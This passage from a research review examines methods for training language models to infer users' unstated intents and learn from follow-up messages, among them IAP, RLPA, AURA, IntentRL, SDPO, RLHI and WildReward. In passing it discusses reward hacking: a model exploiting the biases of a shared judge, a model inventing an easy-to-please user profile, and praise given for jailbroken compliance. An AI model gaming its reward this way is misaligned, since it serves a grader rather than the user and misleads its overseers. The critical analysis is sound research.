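Amirizaniani and colleagues tested IAP on LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and compared IAP with four alternatives. In the first, the model answers without any information about the user. In *implicit intent*, the untrained model infers the user's intent as it reasons, without writing a separate list. In *explicit intent*, the untrained model receives the intents that IAP wrote. In *best-of-five fine-tuning*, the model writes five answers to each question and trains on the one with the highest rubric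 score.

| Model | No user information | Implicit intent | Explicit intent | Best-of-five fine-tuning | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.457 |
| Gemma3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.546 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.579 |
| Gemma3-12B, base | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
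| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.595 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
| Mean | 0.488 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.544 |

IAP scored highest with every model. On average, it beat the strongest alternative by about 7.5% in relative terms, or 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

The middle columns matter most for the argument about explicit modelling. Giving an untrained model IAP's list of intents raised the average by only 0.005 over letting it infer the intent itself. The trained model scored another 0.044 higher. If the list contained useful information about the user, the untrained model should have gained more from reading it. Amirizaniani and colleagues conclude that intent helps most when it is part of the model's own reasoning. A simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well: reinforcement learning trained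 the model to write answers the judge scores highly. Training a model with the same reward but no intent list would separate the two explanations, but Amirizaniani and colleagues report no such comparison.

They do report how the trained model performs without its list of intents. The instruction-tuned Qwen model averaged 0.49 with its own intents and 0.08 with none. They take such drops as evidence that the answers depend on the inferred intent. But the same model scored 0.383 before training with no information about the user, so missing information can't explain a score as low as 0.08. The trained model had probably come to depend on the format, and its answers got much worse when the format changed.

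Even a random intent, taken from another question in the same subject area, produced better answers than no intent in all 18 combinations of model and subject area. The intent's content still has some effect, since random intents from the same area beat random intents from a different area every time.

The penalty for resembling or losing to the plain answer seems essential. Without it, IAP averaged 0.505, almost exactly the score of best-of-five fine-tuning, so listing intents and rewarding the rubric score was not enough to beat the simpler method. The result is also sensitive to the number of responses sampled per question. IAP averaged 0.507 with three responses instead of five, and 0.522 with seven. These differences are large relative to the total gain of 0.04.

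### The judge and the narrative

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both rewards and grades the answers, so a bias towards, for example, answers that name every aspect in turn could inflate IAP's score. Best-of-five fine-tuning also uses rubric scores, but only to choose among answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers it would rarely have written, which gives it more opportunity to exploit the judge's biases. A second judge or a sample of human ratings would have helped detect this.

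The other difficulty is the input. Amirizaniani and colleagues present IAP as inferring intent from a single question, but their definition of a question includes a narrative of the user's situation. In their example, someone who asks "Should I quit my job?" also explains that they have spent four years at the company, feel constantly exhausted, and could afford to leave. The person even wonders whether this is burnout or a sign that they are no longer happy there, so a reader hardly needs to infer what they want to know.

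Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* that the narrative is also the source of the rubric. A model that reads the narrative therefore sees the source of the criteria the judge will use to grade it. The prompts that Amirizaniani and colleagues print have a place only for the question, so it is unclear which of the compared systems received the narrative.

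Qiu and colleagues reran IAP while testing their own method, GRASP. Their models received the question and ten relevant entries from the user's earlier questions. The researchers also tested PlanPers, which trains a separate planner to predict the rubric's aspects and passes the resulting plan to the answering model.

| Model | Best-of-five fine-tuning | IAP | PlanPers | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
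| Gemma2-9B | 0.420 | 0.398 | 0.461 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.444 | 0.484 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.459 | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.614 | 0.618 |

IAP beat best-of-five fine-tuning on two models and lost to it on the other two. With Qwen3-4B, it did no better than the untrained model given no user information (0.501). These results don't refute the original one, since researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but they show that the gain isn't dependable.

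PlanPers beat IAP on three of the four models. Its planner learns from the true aspects, whereas IAP learns about intent only through the score of the final answer. This result supports training the inference directly. But GRASP scored highest without writing any plan or intent. During training, a copy of the model that can read the rubric supplies target probabilities for each token, and the model learns to match them without the rubric. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled the rubrics between questions, the Gemma2-9B score fell from 0.526 to 0.405, so GRASP's gain depends on criteria that fit the question. The comparison suggests that information about what users want is useful in training, and that the model doesn't have to state it before answering.

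### Rewarding the inference as well as the answer

IAP's reward doesn't depend on whether the stated intent is true. Amirizaniani and colleagues score only the final answer, so they don't have to label intents. A response could claim that the user wants permission to resign, then give balanced advice, and earn the same reward as one with an accurate list of intents. A user can read the list but can't be sure that it is correct or that it explains the answer. Written assumptions may still be useful, for example in exposing a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

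In *RLPA*, the method of Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, the reward does cover the inference. The model talks with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, who has a fixed profile of attributes such as preferences, personality traits and goals, and reveals them gradually. At every turn the model writes both a reply and its current estimate of the profile. If P is the true profile and P̂ the estimate, the profile reward is

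R_profile = 2 |P̂ ∩ P| / (|P̂| + |P|)

Suppose the user has five attributes and the model lists four, three of them correctly. The reward is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5) = 0.67. Adding a wrong fifth attribute would lower it to 0.60, which discourages wild guessing.

A second reward measures how well the reply suits the profile. It is zero unless the reply is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. The judge compares the reply with the inferred profile, not the true one, so with this reward alone a model could invent a user who is easy to please and write for that person. The profile reward discourages this.

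Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLPA and tested it on ALOE, a benchmark of conversations with profiled users. It scored 73.4, compared with 44.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 45.3 after direct preference optimisation. When the test profiles used unfamiliar kinds of attribute, it scored 52.7, compared with 24.4 and 27.3. RLPA also gives the model practice in live conversation, so these large differences don't isolate the effect of rewarding the profile.

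The method also needs the right answer in advance, and real users don't come with profiles as simulated ones do. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses records with annotated intents instead of simulated profiles. Its model learns to choose from a fixed set of intent labels, and its reward depends on whether the label is correct. For example, a reader who highlights a technical term may want its definition, a comparison with related terms or an account of its origin. The model also learns when to consult the user's past behaviour before deciding. A fixed set of labels makes the inference easy to check, but no set could have included the cover-letter applicant's wish to leave out the IB.

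### Inferring what to look up

In some tasks, the assistant guesses what the user needs in order to decide what information to fetch. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a simulated town whose characters have hidden states. If a user asks "where is Lin Wei?", the visible scene shows that she is in the café. But the user may want to know whether she is free to talk, and the assistant can find that out only by using a tool to look up her private state.

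Before using any tool, AURA writes down the literal request, the needs that may lie behind it, and a *gap score* from 0 to 1 for how far the request is from those needs. The score sets the maximum number of lookups. For the question about Lin Wei, AURA lists two things the user may want to know, whether she is free and whether she is taking a break, and gives a gap score of 0.6. This score allows three lookups, but AURA stops after two because it has found that she is busy.

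On 100 questions written to conceal a need, a model judge scored how well each answer addressed the need. AURA averaged 0.804. An assistant with the same tools but no intent step scored 0.733, and one that answered literally from the visible scene scored 0.223. Most of the improvement over the literal answers therefore came from having tools. Intent inference added 0.071 on average. It raised the score most, by 0.29, on questions about whether someone was available, but lowered it by 0.09 on questions that concealed a longer-term goal.

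A smaller test included the condition that nobody has published for ExpectBench, in which the system receives the true intent.

| Condition, 25 questions | Score for addressing the need |
|---|---|
| Literal answer | 0.216 |
| Tools, no intent inference | 0.640 |
| AURA | 0.803 |
| Private state always looked up | 0.851 |
| True intent supplied | 0.861 |

Measured this way, AURA achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that came from knowing the true intent. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too small to establish that knowing the true intent works better than AURA's guess. An assistant that always looked up the private state did nearly as well as one that knew the intent, so in this town that fixed rule could almost replace inference, though it would be a poor rule wherever private information deserves protection.

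The rest of the analysis narrows the claim further. AURA uses its inference to set the lookup limit and to recommend particular tools. With the limit alone, it scored 0.827 on the 100 questions, higher than the full system's 0.804. The inference helped AURA decide whether to look further, but the tool recommendations lowered the score. A version that used simple rules instead of a language model scored only 0.368 on the smaller test, so the decision requires some understanding of the question.

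AURA did less well with human raters than with the model judge. Eight raters compared it with the version that had no intent step. They found no significant advantage and rated AURA lower for factual accuracy. Its answers were almost twice as long and sometimes added claims that its lookups didn't support. The score depends only on whether an answer mentions the hidden need. GPT-4o-mini was also both the assistant and the judge in the main tests.

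### Questions before a long task

AURA can look up what it doesn't know, but a user's wishes are rarely in a database. *Deep research* agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a strong reason to ask the user first, because a run can take half an hour and a report on the wrong subject wastes all of it. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who requests a report about deep research agents and cares only about commercial products. An agent that doesn't ask might write about the technical literature instead.

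Luo and colleagues treat asking as a *partially observed decision problem*, in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world.

| Part of the problem | In IntentRL |
|---|---|
| State | The user's complete intent, hidden and unchanging |
| Observation | The request, and the questions and replies so far |
| Action | The next question |
| Transition | The user's reply, which depends on the intent, the conversation and the question |
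| Reward | The value of the information the question seeks |

They built the training data from 50 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of research requests with grading rubrics. They removed the explicit constraints from each detailed request and used them as "shallow" intents for the agent to recover. The "deep" intents came from rubric requirements that depend on the user's preferences. They arranged questions about both kinds in a graph, so that each question appears only after the ones it depends on, and followed different paths through the graph to generate 2,347 turns of dialogue.

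The reward for a question combines its similarity to the nearest intent still worth asking about, R_con, with a format score, R_fmt. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more:

R = 2 R_con + R_fmt

A good single question with a similarity of 0.7 scores 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.4. If the question repeats an earlier one or strays from the subject, a penalty replaces the first term. The penalty for a first repetition is −4, so even a well-formed repeat scores −4 + 1 = −3. The penalties apply only to training that includes conversations with a simulated user, because the recorded dialogues contain no such mistakes.

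The best system, a trained agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, asked nine questions per task. About 36% of its questions matched a recorded intent (precision), and together they uncovered 27% of the simulated users' intents (recall). For the clarifying questions built into OpenAI's research agent, precision was 11% and recall was 7%. Luo and colleagues swap the definitions of precision and recall at one point, but their discussion of the results uses the usual meanings.

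The reports improved all the same. The table gives overall scores on 50 other DeepResearch Bench tasks.

| Research agent | No questions | The agent's own questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 42.1 |

These gains partly reflect the test's design. The simulated user's deep intents come from the rubrics that grade the report, so a good question reveals part of the marking scheme, which may not match what a real person making the request would want. Results on a third benchmark, which pairs tasks with real users' profiles, are less open to this objection. IntentRL's questions raised the personalisation score there for all four agents, for example from 5.29 to 6.10 for OpenAI's. The Qwen agent's own questions lowered its score from 5.73 to 4.59, so asking poorly chosen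 questions may be worse than asking none.

Simulated users also never lose patience. Asking nine questions instead of three nearly doubled the share of intents uncovered, from 14% to 27%, but the reports got worse beyond nine. Luo and colleagues didn't test how many questions real people would tolerate. Their set-up also leaves out users who work out what they want along the way.

### Choosing what to ask

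An agent can ask fewer questions if it asks only about wishes that it can't satisfy together. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues develop this idea in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025, published at AAAI in 2026). Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre. She may be looking forward to both, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they are unavoidable. The agent knows about the metro and plans a route that shows her neither.

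Tulli and colleagues call a state that every successful route must pass through a *bottleneck*. They assume that the user's unstated goals are among the bottlenecks in her own picture of the task. The agent doesn't know that picture, so it considers a set of possible ones and collects the bottlenecks from all of them. If it can visit every one on the way to the goal, it does so and asks nothing. Otherwise, it chooses the question with the lowest expected cost:

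Q((B, K), s) = C(s) + P(s wanted) × V(B∖{s}, K ∪ {s}) + P(s not wanted) × V(B∖{s}, K)

B contains the bottlenecks the agent hasn't asked about, K contains the goals the user has confirmed, and C(s) is the cost of asking about s. V is the expected cost of the remaining questions. V is zero once the agent can satisfy everything in B and K, or has determined that it can't satisfy K.

Suppose the agent can take the tourist over the river or through the centre, but not both, and she is equally likely to want or not want each place. The agent asks about the river first. If she doesn't want it, the agent goes through the centre and asks nothing more. If she does, it has to ask about the centre too. The expected number of questions is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, compared with 2 for always asking about both places.

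Tulli and colleagues found larger savings in simulated mazes. On 8-by-8 grids, their method averaged 3.2 questions in three of the four environments, compared with 11.6 when asking about every bottleneck. It saved no questions in the fourth. They ran no study with people. They assume that people can recognise a wish when someone names it, even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand. This is more plausible than expecting people to specify everything they want.

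The same principle applies to writing tasks, although they have no map of states. An assistant needn't ask whether a cover letter should be brief or specific, because the letter can be both. Whether to mention the IB is a better question, because the assistant has to either include it or leave it out.

### When a question beats a guess

Whether to ask at all depends on how much a wrong guess would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right and L the time lost if it is wrong. A question takes the user *c* minutes and has a chance *u* of uncovering the mistake. Guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p) L. Asking first costs c + (1 − u)(1 − p) L, so the question is worthwhile if

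c < u (1 − p) L

Suppose the guess is right 70% of the time, a question takes one minute, and *u* is 0.36, roughly the share of IntentRL's questions that matched an intent. The other numbers are invented.

| | Research report | Cover letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost to a wrong guess | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Expected cost of guessing | 9.0 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Expected cost of asking first | 1 + 0.64 × 9.0 = 6.8 minutes | 1 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 1.4 minutes |
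| Better choice | Ask | Guess |

With these numbers, asking saves time on average only if a wrong guess wastes more than about nine minutes. A better question would lower that threshold, but for the letter, even a question certain to uncover the mistake would take one minute of the applicant's time and save him an average of 0.6 minutes. It makes more sense to show him a draft and let him object, provided the assistant can learn from the objection.

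## Learning from follow-up messages without a separate expectation model

LENS trains a connector to predict written expectations extracted from users' objections to drafts. A developer could instead train the model on the conversations themselves, so that it answers later requests better without first predicting what the user expects. If this works as well, a separate expectation model is unnecessary.

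### From a complaint to a weight update

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). *Distillation* usually means training one model to imitate another. In SDPO, a model learns to imitate the way it would have answered if it had already read the user's next message. The method has four steps:

1. Cut each conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including a request, y is the assistant's reply and o is the user's next message.
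2. Compute the probability the model assigns to each token of y, given x and the earlier tokens of y.
3. Compute these probabilities again with o added to the prompt, introduced as a future user message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new reply in this step, but only re-scores the old one.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model's ordinary probabilities move towards those from step 3.

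The training signal for the *i*-th token is

A_i = log [π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here π_θ is the probability assigned by the model with weights θ, and y_<i stands for the tokens before the *i*-th. With a step size η, the basic update for one reply is

θ ← θ + η Σ_i A_i ∇_θ log π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)

The gradient ∇_θ gives the direction in which changing the weights makes a token more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction when A_i is positive and in the opposite direction when A_i is negative.

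Suppose the cover letter that the applicant called "a bit grandiose" contained the word "unparalleled", and the model gave this word a probability of 0.10 before reading the complaint and 0.02 afterwards. A_i would be ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.61, and training would make the word less likely. A plainer word whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.15 would have an A_i of +0.41. The model has to interpret the complaint to re-score the letter, but it never writes down what the applicant expects.

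Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. They assume that users choose their messages according to how rewarding they find them, and that the model updates on a message by Bayes' theorem. The average log ratio for a whole reply then equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised. The normalising term also depends on the reply, so increasing the log ratio doesn't necessarily increase the reward.

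Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the reply, but these should have little effect on what the model learns. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The second message hardly changes the email's probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. But a request to make an email more formal strongly penalises words such as "Hey" and "Just".

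A follow-up that extends the task is a harder case than either example. When the user with the fantasy game asked for real nations as inspiration, he was still talking about the same six countries, so SDPO could penalise parts of a reply that had done everything he originally asked.

### What 14,000 conversations changed

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. ExpectBench also draws on WildChat. After they removed conversations without a follow-up, about 14,000 remained, which yielded around 50,000 triples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models in training re-scored text they hadn't produced. This makes the update a biased approximation of the one the theory describes.

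They tested four models before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. ArenaHard-v2 scores creative writing separately from hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
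|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The average gain was 3.3 points on AlpacaEval and less than one point on IFEval. Much of the AlpacaEval gain came from Qwen3-4B, the model on which the researchers tuned the learning rate. Many of the other changes are so small that they could be due to chance, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores.

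The choice of conversations also mattered. Training Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations instead lowered its AlpacaEval gain from 2.6 points to 1.4 and its creative-writing gain from 2.5 to 0.3. The gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT, since ordinary fine-tuning on ChatGPT's logged replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

These benchmarks don't measure whether an answer meets the expectations of the person who asked. A smaller experiment comes closer. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who wanted them concise, casual and beginner-friendly, and it learned from the user's comments on each one. Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the summaries. It preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 comments, and more than 95% of the time after 200.

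Kleine Buening and colleagues also gave an untrained copy of the model the user's full profile in its prompt. The model that learned from comments did as well as this copy, and sometimes better. This is evidence that an explicit expectation model isn't needed, because the written profile was complete and correct, whereas an inferred one would have gaps or errors. But the three preferences applied to every request, and the simulated user's comments were always about them. By contrast, an applicant who dislikes the IB might mention it in only one conversation.

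### Rewriting answers and describing users

Jin and colleagues analyzed WildChat in 2025 and sorted follow-ups into new requests and renewed attempts. They propose two training methods, together called RL from Human Interaction (RLHI).

The first, *user-guided rewrites*, starts from renewed attempts that contain feedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revises the earlier answer using the user's message, and the researchers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the rewrite as the preferred answer. ThoughtTrace later applied the same idea to users' private notes.

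The second method, *user-based rewards*, covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scores them for the user who sent it. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

Both methods use a *persona*, a list of up to five points about how a user likes the assistant to respond. A language model writes it from the user's message history. If p is the persona, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, training increases

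log σ(β [log (π_θ(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p))])

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. Because p appears in every term, the model learns to answer given a description of the user. RLHI therefore does model the user, but a persona describes lasting preferences, not what the user expects from a particular response.

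To test the methods, Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 chose between each new answer and ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new answer, with and without a persona in the model's prompt.

| Training | All messages | All messages, with persona | First requests | First requests, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
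| None | 32.5% | 31.3% | 36.3% | 33.0% |
| Rewrites made without the follow-up | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.2% | 46.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 54.9% | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 48.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 52.5% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

Most of the improvement from rewrites didn't depend on what users said in their follow-ups. Training on rewrites made without the follow-up accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained without a persona, and using the follow-ups added the other 5.7. The follow-ups helped more on first requests, where they added 9.8 points. This result matters most for anticipating expectations because corrections from past conversations improved answers before users had corrected anything in the new ones.

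The persona made the untrained model slightly worse and the trained models slightly better, so a persona seems to help only a model that has learned to use it. Even this gain is uncertain, because the judge also used a persona written from the same history under the same instructions, and an answer could win by matching that persona without pleasing the user. In a separate human study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they rated answers to sampled WildChat messages rather than to their own requests.

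On AlpacaEval, which has no user history, user-based rewards raised the win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%, while rewards that ignored the persona raised it to 77.0%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from optimising against a general reward model.

Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages to ChatGPT but had Llama reconstruct the assistant's replies, to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text. A complaint in their training data may therefore describe a fault that ChatGPT's reply had and Llama's doesn't.

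### Most follow-ups are not feedback

Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 WildChat follow-ups by what they showed about the previous reply. It labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers inspected a sample of 200 by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, while the other 14% were relevant follow-up questions. If these shares hold for the full set, roughly 70% of all follow-ups give no information about the previous reply.

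WildReward is a reward model trained on filtered follow-up messages from users. A classifier sorts the messages into five levels, from rejection to clear satisfaction, with a neutral level in the middle as the default. The researchers count neutral messages as positive if they are close to positive feedback on a similar subject, which added about 12,310 examples. Another check corrects cases where a user complained because the model had rightly refused a harmful request. The researchers then discard the remaining neutral messages, which leaves 186,000 examples on a scale from 1 to 4.

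WildReward estimates the probability that the label y exceeds each level and adds the results:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. Because the score is absolute, developers can compare answers to different requests.

The check on refusals changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, but it raised the share of test pairs in which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. A small number of unjustified complaints can therefore make a model much less likely to prefer correct refusals.

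When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. This shows that filtered feedback can train a useful reward model for general quality, but it is weaker evidence about users' expectations, for two reasons. First, the classifier's instructions let it label an unclear message by judging the answer's quality itself, so some labels reflect the classifier's assessment rather than the user's. Second, in one test of whether the reward model could predict feedback, the researchers treated complaints that reflected personal preference as noise and removed them, which would probably have excluded the applicant's objection to the IB.

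Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of user feedback found problems with praise as well. In conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to get a model to break its rules, and users were praising it for complying. Training a model to repeat praised answers and avoid criticised ones gave mixed results.

The paper's own remedy is to use what the complaint says, not just whether it is negative. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers using the user's complaint, and smaller models were then trained on the rewrites. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same requests from scratch. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by people, while WildBench's requests are longer and more complex.

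| Conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are clear and detailed, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. If so, explicit expectation models could have the same problem, since an inferred wish for brevity could override a detailed request for a long answer.

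Jin and colleagues got better results than Liu and colleagues with much the same idea, perhaps because they filtered their data. They removed low-quality prompts and discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer. Training on user-guided rewrites raised scores on their user-based test by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 without them. They also trained on pairs of good and bad answers, while Liu and colleagues trained only on the good ones.

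### When the gains fade

These experiments mostly train a model once on a fixed set of conversations. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that keep learning from their own work. Each model does 30 tasks a day and trains every night on the attempts that a judge accepts. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations with different judges, and some covered a simulated year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated.

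In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 0.6-billion-parameter model started at about 13 points out of 100 on held-out tasks. When it was trained only on purchases that actually succeeded, it reached 62 within a week and stayed near that level. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after a week but 27 after two. A version that also received the user's comments ended the year at 5.

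Kongsilp then used a separate frozen model to determine from the user's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. The second version of this model scored politeness as approval. One shopper wanted loafers, but the assistant bought nothing. He thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the frozen model gave his reaction the top score. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night, having trained on a few failures scored this way.

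The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the scores of the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

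Interpreting users' reactions accurately is of little use when users don't know whether the assistant succeeded. In τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation, the customer can't see whether the assistant has changed the booking correctly. Customers often sincerely thanked the assistant for failed attempts, and 80% of the conversations the frozen model accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so the misplaced thanks don't explain the whole decline.

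Kongsilp concludes that the models kept their gains from users only if the judge rejected failed attempts and users could tell whether the task had been done. The decline by day 60 suggests that even these conditions may not be enough. The model in WebShop also mainly learned a simple skill, completing a purchase, and SDPO might behave differently because it can learn from complaints as well as approval. But the condition about visible outcomes applies to chat too. The applicant could see at once that his letter was grandiose, but not how the school would react to it.

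### The missing comparison

The case for direct training is strongest for wishes many users share. A model can learn to write plainer letters from other people's complaints, and in Jin and colleagues' test this kind of learning carried over to first requests. Where users differ, a persona or training on one person's comments seems to help. Like LENS, neither approach can infer a wish from a first request that gives no sign of it.

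LENS beat two forms of direct training, but both used supervised fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred answers alone worked worse than training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Li and colleagues may therefore have compared LENS with a weak form of direct training. They report no comparison with SDPO or user-guided rewrites.

None of the five papers discussed here uses the same data and test to compare learning directly from follow-ups with predicting expectations. In the closest result, Qiu and colleagues found that GRASP, which writes no plan, beat a method that predicts one. But GRASP learned from rubrics, not from users' messages.

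ExpectBench's 6,000 training conversations would allow a fairer test. Researchers could train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with LENS, a second with SDPO on the original follow-ups, a third on user-guided rewrites, and a fourth with SDPO on the extracted expectations instead of the follow-ups. All four would answer the same test requests. Comparing the second and fourth copies would show whether extraction removes noise or loses useful detail.

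LENS would have an advantage on ExpectBench because its training targets come from the same extraction procedure as the test criteria. The researchers would therefore also need to have users rate answers to their own requests. If SDPO matched LENS on both measures, the main remaining reason to use LENS would be that it leaves the main model's weights unchanged.

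## Whether the measured gains hold up

LENS raised both models' scores on ExpectBench's 6,000 test requests. It also beat the two kinds of fine-tuning that Li and colleagues compared it with, SFT-Exp (training on the recorded expectations) and SFT-Resp (training on answers GPT-4o wrote to meet those expectations).

| System | Llama-3.1-8B | Gain | Mistral-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.17 | – | 2.39 | – |
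| SFT-Exp | 2.21 | 0.04 | 2.39 | 0.00 |
| SFT-Resp | 2.33 | 0.16 | 2.44 | 0.05 |
| LENS | 2.37 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.11 |

These gains are small on a scale that ends at 5. The original Llama was 2.83 points short of a full score, and LENS closed about 7% of that gap. For Mistral, it closed about 4%. With about three expectations per request, a gain of 0.20 is roughly equivalent to one expectation rising by one step in six out of ten answers. LENS's lead over SFT-Resp is 0.04 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral, equivalent to about one step in every nine answers for Llama and one in every six for Mistral.

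The choice of model affects scores more than LENS does. Mistral without LENS scored 2.39, slightly above Llama with it, and the best unmodified open-weight model scored 2.69, compared with 2.50 for the best model using LENS. A developer could presumably add LENS to a better model too, but it helped Mistral only about half as much as the weaker Llama, and two models are too few to tell whether the benefit would keep shrinking as models improve.

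### Does LENS reach deeper expectations?

Li and colleagues argue that training on answers mainly improves format and style and "fails to capture deeper, implicit expectations", whereas LENS improves both style and the handling of implicit expectations. They had earlier identified Versatility, Compliance and Practicality as the dimensions that require a deeper understanding of the task. The gains over the original models are a test of this claim.

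| Dimension | Llama, SFT-Resp | Llama, LENS | Mistral, SFT-Resp | Mistral, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Contextuality | 0.18 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Creativity | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Engagement | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Empathy | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
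| Compliance | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Practicality | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Versatility | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

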